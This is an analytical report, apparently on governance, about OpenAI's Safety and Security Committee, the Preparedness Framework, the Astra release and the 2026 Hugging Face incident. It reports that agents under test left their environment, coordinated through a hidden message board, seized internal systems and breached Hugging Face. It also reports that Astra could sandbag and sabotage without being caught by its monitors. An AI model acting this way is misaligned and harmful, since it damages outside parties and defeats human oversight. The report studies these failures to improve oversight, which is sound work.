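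Nothing in the memorandum ends the committee's powers or cancels the Class N shares when the company lists. Aguilar and Bracy stress that the nonprofit could sell its whole 26% stake and still control the company's board. But it would lose its votes against the removal of directors, and new shares issued in a listing would dilute those votes even if it kept the stake. Paragraph 2 leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up the Class N shares. If investors demanded that as a condition of listing, the directors could agree, though they would have to justify the decision under their duty to the mission. They would probably also have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would change who controls the company.

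Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing. The request is reasonable because the memorandum gives little detail about how long the approval contract lasts. Paragraph 13 forbids the company to end the agreement on staff and resources without the nonprofit's consent, but paragraph 9 contains no similar protection for the approval right.

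A listing would also increase the pressure on the committee. If the committee halted an important release, the share price could fall within minutes. The members would be legally right to ignore the fall, but their colleagues on the company's board would have to answer to the shareholders for it.

A listing could help in other ways. US securities rules generally require a company going public to file its material contracts, so the approval contract might finally become public. Delaware law requires shareholders to own 2% of a public benefit corporation's shares to sue over its balancing duty, but once the shares are listed, $2 million worth is enough if that is less. If the lower threshold also applies to OpenAI's stricter safety rule, many more shareholders could sue. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to pause the listing or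 attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks in its governance. The coalition says its concern is for investors, but the public would also learn from those disclosures how much power the committee has.

### Is the nonprofit's control real?

The attorneys general compared the deal with OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. Jennings said that after "a long and intensive negotiation" OpenAI had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Her office hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis & Company to examine the plan. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* also quotes Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware. He called the public benefit corporation "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies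 with goals beyond profit for shareholders, and liked its use in this deal.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the attorneys general had preserved a form of nonprofit control that no longer worked. Its co-president Robert Weissman called that control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written before the deal, argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023. Weissman's claim is too strong, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman that month. But the board had to take him back within days, so the episode supports Weissman's broader point about as much as it contradicts him. Because his objection is about conduct, the terms of the agreements can't answer it. Only a record of the committee using its power could,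 and Kolter's 2026 testimony about delayed releases is the first public evidence of one.

Not For Private Gain took a position between the two. It called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the first proposal, and it considered the approval right the most important change. It also worried that the nonprofit's warrant for more shares, which could bring in a great deal of money if the company grows fast, might tempt the committee to approve models too readily. Under paragraph 8, the members are supposed to ignore the warrant, but a rule about what people may consider is hard to enforce.

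Two former OpenAI employees disagreed about how much the overlap between the boards matters. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, who helped organise Not For Private Gain, said the overlap significantly undermined the power to hire and fire directors. Todor Markov thought the directors' duty to the mission partly solved the problem, because it gave the attorneys general a continuing reason to intervene. Markov is right about the law, but an attorney general can enforce that duty only after learning of a breach, while Hedley's concern applies to every decision, including the many that outsiders never hear about.

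### If the committee objects to a release

Suppose the company wants to release a model that has passed all its thresholds, but a majority of the committee thinks the tests missed a serious danger. Kolter has read the company's board papers under paragraph 10. The committee has questioned staff and reviewed the evaluations under paragraph 9. It votes to halt the release until the company runs further tests.

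The company replies that the model met every requirement in the Preparedness Framework. The committee can still halt the release under paragraph 11. Executives then point out that a delay will cost billions of dollars and let a competitor launch first. Under paragraph 8, neither the committee nor the company's board may take the lost revenue into account.

A cleverer executive would appeal to the mission, arguing that humanity may be worse off if a less careful competitor gets ahead, and that people will wait longer for whatever good the model could do. Paragraph 8 allows this argument, and the committee might sincerely accept it. Commercial pressure can therefore return to the discussion as a claim about humanity's interests, and an outsider would have difficulty telling the two apart.

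If the committee still objects, the company lacks the approval it needs, and releasing the model anyway would probably breach the approval contract. The memorandum gives the company's board no power to overrule the committee. The nonprofit could ask a court to block the release and use its Class N shares to dismiss the directors responsible. California could also go to court in San Francisco if it found out in time.

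The company's best remaining option would be to appeal to the nonprofit's other directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board. They could try to persuade the committee, or they could replace some of its members and have the new committee vote again. They might not have to warn California before replacing members. But they would be bound by their duty to the mission, and changing the membership in the middle of a dispute would look very bad in court. The committee should therefore win as long as its members don't back down and the nonprofit's other directors leave them in place.

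## How does a model release reach the committee, and has it ever said no?

The committee is the last of several groups to look at a model before OpenAI releases it. Staff test the model, an internal advisory group assesses the risk, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides whether to go ahead. The committee can still hold the release back. According to Kolter, it had formally asked for a delay twice by May 2026. There is no public record of it refusing a release outright.

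### Testing and rating a model

Most of the rules for this process are in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could cause such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research to the point where a model helps improve itself.

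OpenAI has set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three. A model is High for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

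Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment. The testers use a version that rarely refuses requests, along with the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. Staff then put the results in a Capabilities Report.

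It became less clear in August 2026 who does this work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This matters to the committee because it depends on these tests and doesn't run its own.

### The advisory group and the chief executive

The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve red-teaming by human experts or tests by outside organisations.

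If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, in which staff explain how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those safeguards work, and how much risk remains. They have to consider both a malicious user and a model that causes harm on its own. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. Under the framework, the group is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

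The group only gives advice. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning chief executive Altman or a person he designates, formally makes every final decision, including whether to release each model and whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Everyone who advises Altman before the release decision works for him.

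The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure for what is sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than the first, particularly because it covers the risk of misaligned models inside the company. It also criticizes the sections on safeguards for specifying no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That is a fair criticism, though nobody yet knows how to put a reliable number on most of these risks. The committee therefore can't simply check whether a model has passed, so it has to form its own view of the evidence.

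The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Management would be the first to judge whether OpenAI had met these conditions.

### Where the committee can reverse a decision

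Under the framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review management's decisions and demand reports. It is the full board that can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. The 2025 agreements give the committee more power, and paragraph 11 of California's memorandum lets it halt a release itself.

OpenAI has not updated the framework to match the agreements. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the text still reflects neither the split between the nonprofit and the company nor the committee's power to require safeguards. An employee who relied on it would think the committee has less power than it does.

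The framework has no rule on when the committee must see a model or how much time it gets to review one. OpenAI promised in September 2024 that management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and Kolter mentioned a "final review" in his testimony, so the committee probably sees major models before launch. It is unclear whether it also sees smaller updates. These can matter too, and the framework covers updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

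This process leaves out some of the harms Kolter considers part of the committee's job, such as the effect of chatbots on mental health, because they fall outside the framework's three categories. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being separately. In 2025 it also moved the risk of political persuasion out of the framework. The committee can ask about these subjects, but the framework does not require anyone to report to it on them.

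### Training and internal use

By the time a model is ready for release, OpenAI's staff may have used it for weeks. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous during that period too, and possibly during training.

The framework covers some of this, including significant AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For Critical models, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

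The committee's role in these earlier stages is much less certain. The framework describes the advisory group reviewing each deployment, and it has no step at which a training run goes to the committee for approval. Because the committee can review management's decisions in general, it could review a decision to continue training if it knew about it. Its explicit power to halt, in paragraph 11, applies to releases.

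OpenAI has since accepted that training needs more formal control. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. This was still only a plan two months after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards.

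### Is the 2025 version still in force?

OpenAI does not appear to have replaced its Preparedness Framework. It promised to "evolve our Preparedness Framework" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The items dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include new rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

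The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not done so when it rated a model called Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have drawn them from an existing standard.

OpenAI may have met the wording of the framework, which requires a halt only until the company has "specified" suitable safeguards and doesn't require it to do so in the framework itself. OpenAI described its safeguards for Astra in several posts, and it paused some of the work while it put them in place. But companies set standards in advance so that nobody has to choose them while a valuable model is waiting for release. Without such a standard, OpenAI's management both chose the safeguards and judged whether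 they were enough, which made an independent review by the committee more important than usual.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two frameworks overlap but differ on several points that concern the committee.

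| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the worst risks | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
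| Models | External releases, some internal agents, and Critical models in development | Mainly models that OpenAI has released externally |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them on some tests, where feasible | OpenAI may ask for their input |
| The committee | Can review decisions and require reports | Receives material changes to the framework |

The newer document refers readers to the decision-making appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI approves deployments, and does not create a separate route to the committee. For EU purposes, it gives oversight of the risks to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's most capable models there.

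Not For Private Gain called the new framework "a watered-down version" of the old one. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. The criticism is too sweeping, because the new document covers much smaller disasters and brings back manipulation as a risk. Its third and highest tier for cyberattacks is also defined almost the same way as the Critical threshold.

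The newer document is weaker on what OpenAI must do next, because it doesn't require OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches the highest tier. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. If OpenAI broke its separate promise to halt Critical development, it would therefore probably not face a fine under this provision.

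### What Kolter said under oath

In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

He answered six months later, in his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript for 12 May 2026, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. The verdict was based on Musk's delay in suing and did not address whether Kolter's account was right.

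Kolter's basic claim is credible because he was under oath and was describing formal requests that OpenAI's records should confirm or contradict. But he was testifying for OpenAI about a committee he chairs, so he had some reason to present it as active and on good terms with management. His claim about pushback would be easier to slant than the number of requests, because it depends on what he counts as pushback. For example, an executive who asks whether a delay is necessary may be resisting it or just asking for information.

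"Sort of formally" could mean a recorded vote, or a request in a meeting that everybody understood to be binding. The public also doesn't know which models he meant, or whether he was describing events before or after the October 2025 agreements.

A request for delay is a conditional refusal, since the model stays unreleased if the company can't meet the committee's conditions. The committee might therefore never need to issue a permanent refusal. But Kolter spoke of a delay in both of his examples, which suggests that the models eventually came out.

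### The Astra decisions

OpenAI's best-documented safety decisions came in August and September 2026, after Kolter's testimony. They were much more disruptive than anything he had described, and none has a documented link to the committee.

OpenAI announced the first on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's uses as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which reported the news first, also attributed the decision to the company and not to any person or group within it.

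On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. After the Hugging Face incident, which it says did not involve Astra, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. Whoever approved the restart was making a decision about development, where the committee's powers are least clear.

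Four days later OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

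In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks in which they could instead attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

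These are large improvements, but a refusal rate of 91.5% means the model complied with roughly one prohibited request in 12. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch those requests, such as automatic filters and limits on who could use the strongest cyber features. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have judged whether refusals and these safeguards together were good enough before leadership decided. OpenAI's post uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the group nor the committee.

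OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, presented it to reporters and called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was speaking for the company, but that does not mean he was the person who approved the release.

A committee had at least one good reason to hesitate over Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI's reasons for going ahead were that the model had behaved this way mainly when instructed to, and that in other tests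 it broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A careful committee could have accepted this argument or asked for better monitoring first. The overview does not mention the committee, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee considered the question.

Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. This is the clearest public example of OpenAI withholding a finished model on safety grounds. The decision did not stop the whole 6.1 series, since OpenAI published a safety report for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. The article attributes the decision only to OpenAI. The advisory group may have recommended against release, Altman may have decided alone, or the committee may have objected.

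Companies usually announce decisions as "we", and the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so this silence doesn't show that the committee did nothing. OpenAI does sometimes name the committee, as when it announced in July that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident. Under the framework, the chief executive or his designee would normally have made the decisions to delay Astra. No available document suggests that the process was different, so there is no good reason to credit the committee with them.

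### How much do two delays show?

They show that the committee has used its authority and that management complied. This greatly weakens the argument, reasonable before May 2026, that the committee's power existed only on paper.

It is hard to judge how often the committee delays releases without knowing how many it reviewed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the models for which the company had published safety findings by April 2025. Five of them came out after the committee gained its power to delay releases in September 2024: o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. At that rate, the committee would have reviewed about 14 major releases by the time Kolter testified, and two formal delays would be one in seven, which would make it fairly active. This is a rough guess, and if the committee also reviewed dozens of smaller updates, it formally delayed very few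 of the releases it saw.

The length and outcome of each delay also matter. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for a new safeguard both count as one delay. The committee probably made the release safer if the company changed the model, its safeguards or the terms of access. If the company only sent more paperwork and then launched the same product, the committee may have learned more without reducing the risk.

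A low count could mean that the committee defers to management. Its part-time members rely on the company for most of their evidence, and they might object only when a report has an obvious gap. This would also explain why executives don't push back, since they have no reason to fight a short delay that does them little harm.

The other explanation is that OpenAI solves most problems before the committee's final review. Staff who know that Kolter will ask about a weak test have a reason to repeat it beforehand, and an executive who expects an objection may postpone the launch. A committee with real influence might then rarely need to use its formal power. Kolter's remark that questions had often delayed models somewhat supports this explanation. So do the Astra decisions, if management made them without being told to. But those decisions came just after a serious public failure and may not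 be typical of OpenAI's earlier behavior.

Kolter's testimony fits the second explanation better, but it doesn't rule out the first, because a committee can ask many questions and still accept every answer. The most telling case would be one in which management recommended a release, the committee disagreed on the substance, and the delay was expensive. Either of the two requests could have been such a case, but no public evidence shows that one was.

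OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing anything useful to an attacker or a competitor. Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose when and how the committee has required safeguards or delayed releases. Even a list without model names would help if it gave the number of reviews, the length of each delay and what the company changed before launch.

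## What did the 2026 Hugging Face incident show about the committee's oversight?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so the Safety and Security Committee would never have had to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May. OpenAI says it briefed the committee after discovering the break-in, but it does not appear to have said whether the committee had heard about the earlier signs.

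The 2025 agreements put the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in "model development and deployment" within the committee's remit. On any ordinary reading, development includes training and internal testing, so the remit covered them. It is harder to say which of the staff's decisions the committee should have made, or at least known about.

### Warnings in May and June

Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) communicating with other agents through an improvised message board. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI was training new research models at the time, so this concerned model development.

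OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board. The committee probably didn't either, since it relies on executives for most of its information.

On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and the activity went on for another week. The committee had reason to care about the rules the staff were following, though no sensible board would ask to approve each such decision itself. In particular, it had reason to care whether any model behaviour obliged staff to stop a test or call someone senior. OpenAI later promised "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns", which suggests the old ones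 were vague.

There may have been other warnings. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites outside researchers who suggest that OpenAI learned by June that its agents were also communicating through a German website, and took steps to cut off their access. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A series of odd events would deserve a director's attention, even if a single one might not.

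### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents' activity took down an internal service. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

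The committee had a stronger claim to be told about the restart than about any other decision before the break-in. Staff knew by then that models had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they had two days to tell a director. Whether the restart also needed the committee's approval depends on the unpublished contract that gives the committee its approval right.

OpenAI's technical report covers the restart in one sentence, "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", which leaves out who made the decision. Nothing public shows that anyone told the committee. The staff seem to have thought the problem was a security flaw that they had now fixed, and the people in charge did not know how much the agents had been cooperating.

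### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on its research systems, and staff began stopping the cybersecurity test that was causing it. On 20 July they connected the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and blocked the test from running at all. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

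The disclosure, OpenAI (2026), contains the first public evidence that the committee knew about the incident. OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls, which it had introduced "at the cost of research velocity". If that wording was in the original post, the committee heard within about two days of the alert, which is quick. But "regularly" is a strange word for a response only two days old, and it may have described planned briefings more than ones already held. OpenAI did not give the date of the first briefing.

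The committee's role then seemed to grow. On 24 July, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI said it would take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI has not explained whether oversight meant that the directors chose the questions and sent back weak answers, or that they listened to a presentation every week. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the response teams reported regularly to "executive leadership", but it did not mention reports to directors. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype, a major development decision that it also did not attribute to the committee.

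The committee was also in the awkward position of overseeing a review of practices it was already supposed to oversee. Boards often do this, and the directors may have been tough on management. But reviewers in this situation are unlikely to examine whether the directors themselves missed something unless the directors insist on it.

Outside investigators could not examine what happened to the team's observation in late May either. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which would also exclude the on-call decision of 27 June. Representative Greg Casar (2026) gives a longer period, starting on 26 June.

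### What the review changed

OpenAI published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside the technical report on 26 August. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the slightly franker post it wrote that they "should have".

Besides tightening the security of its test environments, OpenAI changed how staff watch models and respond to alarms.

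| Subject | At the time of the incident | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models' written reasoning | Did not run on the tests involved | OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The most severe alerts | On-call staff advised that a test could continue | Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
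| Authority to stop and restart work | OpenAI has not said who had it | OpenAI is specifying who decides |
| Telling the committee about an incident | No published rule | No published rule |

The monitoring requirement looks valuable because OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The rule on severe alerts changes the default by requiring staff to stop when they are unsure.

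OpenAI said much less about its directors. At the end of the report's main text, it wrote that the investigation and the fixes had gone through its "established safety governance processes". It then described in general terms what the Safety Advisory Group and the committee do. It did not say when the committee first heard of the problem, what the committee asked for or whether the committee was satisfied. OpenAI did not mention the committee or the board in the blog post. The new incident response plan assigns work to safety and security teams, among others, but OpenAI describes no point at which those teams must inform the committee.

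The committee may have done much that OpenAI didn't disclose. But OpenAI had told the public in July that the committee was overseeing the review, and it could have briefly described that oversight without helping attackers. More may come out, since OpenAI wrote in August that it was still examining how its staff had handled the early signs.

### Can a committee focused on releases catch this?

The Not For Private Gain campaign argued in September that staff had made safety decisions at every step, including how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume after a failure. It said the attorneys general had negotiated over "precisely these types of decisions." The campaign rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that the company's directors consider only the mission in safety matters.

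The evidence does not fully support that rating. Staff may have restarted the tests because of commercial pressure to move quickly, or because they underestimated the problem. OpenAI's account supports the second explanation, though the company has an obvious reason to prefer it. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's directors weighed profit or considered the restart at all. Not For Private Gain also acknowledged that it did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures.

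The critics have a stronger case that oversight built around releases can miss danger during training and testing. The prototype is the obvious example, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, also took part in the break-in while running with reduced safeguards for the test. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during such tests. A committee reviewing a release looks at a model with those protections in place, so it could rightly approve the product and still learn little about what the same model might do in a test without them.

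Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, drew a similar lesson, suggesting that test environments may need the same level of oversight as production systems.

Kolter's own description of the job leaves it unclear whether it included tests like this one. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which sounds broad enough to include a dangerous test. But he went on to talk about issues raised by "these very widely used AI systems", and the prototype had only a handful of users, all at OpenAI.

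The natural reply is that a part-time board committee isn't there to supervise daily operations. OpenAI does not seem to have made this argument in public, but the committee's remit supports it, since it covers "processes and practices" and not each decision. Directors with other jobs can't assess a network alert on a Saturday. If they tried, they would slow down the people who can and make it unclear who was in charge.

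This answer works well for 27 June but less well for the incident as a whole, because many of the failures were in OpenAI's routine practices. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these cybersecurity tests. A director could have asked at any ordinary meeting which tests ran without monitoring, and why. The late-May observation stalled because OpenAI had no reliable way to pass such news from a research team to the people who handled incidents. A committee can also look into that a few times a year. Perhaps this one did, and management told it that improvements were coming.

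The committee needed a rule requiring the company to tell it promptly when a model takes control of the company's own systems. Such a rule would have applied on 5 July and given the directors two days to object to the restart, without requiring them to run the tests or approve each one. They might still not have objected if they had received the same reassuring account as everyone else.

### Questions from Congress and the states

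On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general made the first formal demands of OpenAI, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They told the company to preserve its records, including any on "oversight to ensure the safety of any evaluation", and asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it could run them responsibly. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

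The attorneys general of California and Delaware did not sign the letter, although only their offices have restructuring agreements to enforce. They may not have needed to sign, because the agreements already give them regular meetings with OpenAI.

In Congress, Casar asked OpenAI on 10 August when it had first learned of the incident. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by pointing to material it had already published, and Casar called the response "insufficient". He listed two governance questions among those still unanswered. The first was who had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, at what level and when. The second was how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authority, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. An honest answer to the second would show whether the committee had been hearing about such events.

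Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew what the agents were doing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he asked OpenAI to provide, by 1 October, internal communications and the reasoning behind leaders' decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

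In a letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked when the committee learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors. He also asked whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations or failed to carry them out.

Blumenthal described the committee as a body that makes recommendations to the board, which was true in May 2024 but leaves out the powers it has gained since. OpenAI could therefore answer his last question truthfully by saying it had never rejected a recommendation, without revealing whether the committee had used its approval right or whether anyone had given it the chance to.

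He set a deadline of 24 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, though it may have replied to his office privately.

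## Is the committee independent enough and equipped for the job?

Whether the committee could have done more about the Hugging Face incident depends partly on who its members are and what help they have. The committee is fairly independent of OpenAI's management but less independent of the company's board, because three of its five members also sit on the board. All five work part-time, and OpenAI has not publicly identified any staff who work for them.

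### Nine directors on both boards

Kolter chairs the committee, and Christiano joined it in September 2026. The other three members are D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, assuming none of them has stepped down without an announcement since the restructuring.

The nonprofit's board has 11 directors. Besides the committee's members, they are Taylor, Altman, the former Gates Foundation chief executive Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the infrastructure investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, and the bank heads David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Vélez and Vince joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter and Christiano also sits on the company's board, and nobody appears to sit only on the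 company's board.

| | Nonprofit's directors | Of these, also on the company's board | Committee members | Of these, also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 (88%) | 4 | 3 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 4 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 (82%) | 5 | 3 |

The balance on the committee has shifted since the restructuring, although the overlap between the boards has barely changed. Assuming the committee decides by simple majority, Kolter used to need the votes of two of the three directors who also serve the company to stop a release, whereas he and Christiano now need only one. The other three members can still outvote them, and Kolter and Christiano have two of the 11 votes on the full board, which controls who sits on the committee.

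### Divided duties

The nonprofit's directors have a duty only to the mission, while the company's directors usually have to weigh shareholders' interests too. The two duties should not conflict on safety decisions, because the agreements rule out considering profit in them. Legally, D'Angelo should reason the same way about a dangerous model on either board.

The duties conflict when directors have to decide whether something is a safety matter. In its Charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could cost shareholders a fortune. A director on both boards could treat the decision as a safety matter and disregard those losses, or treat it as business strategy and consider them.

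Directors who sit on both boards can also end up on both sides of a negotiation. When the nonprofit's board decides what resources it can reasonably demand from the company, nine of its 11 members are also responsible for the company's budget.

Even where the law is clear, a director who spends the morning on a model's revenue forecast can't easily ignore it when the committee discusses the same model in the afternoon.

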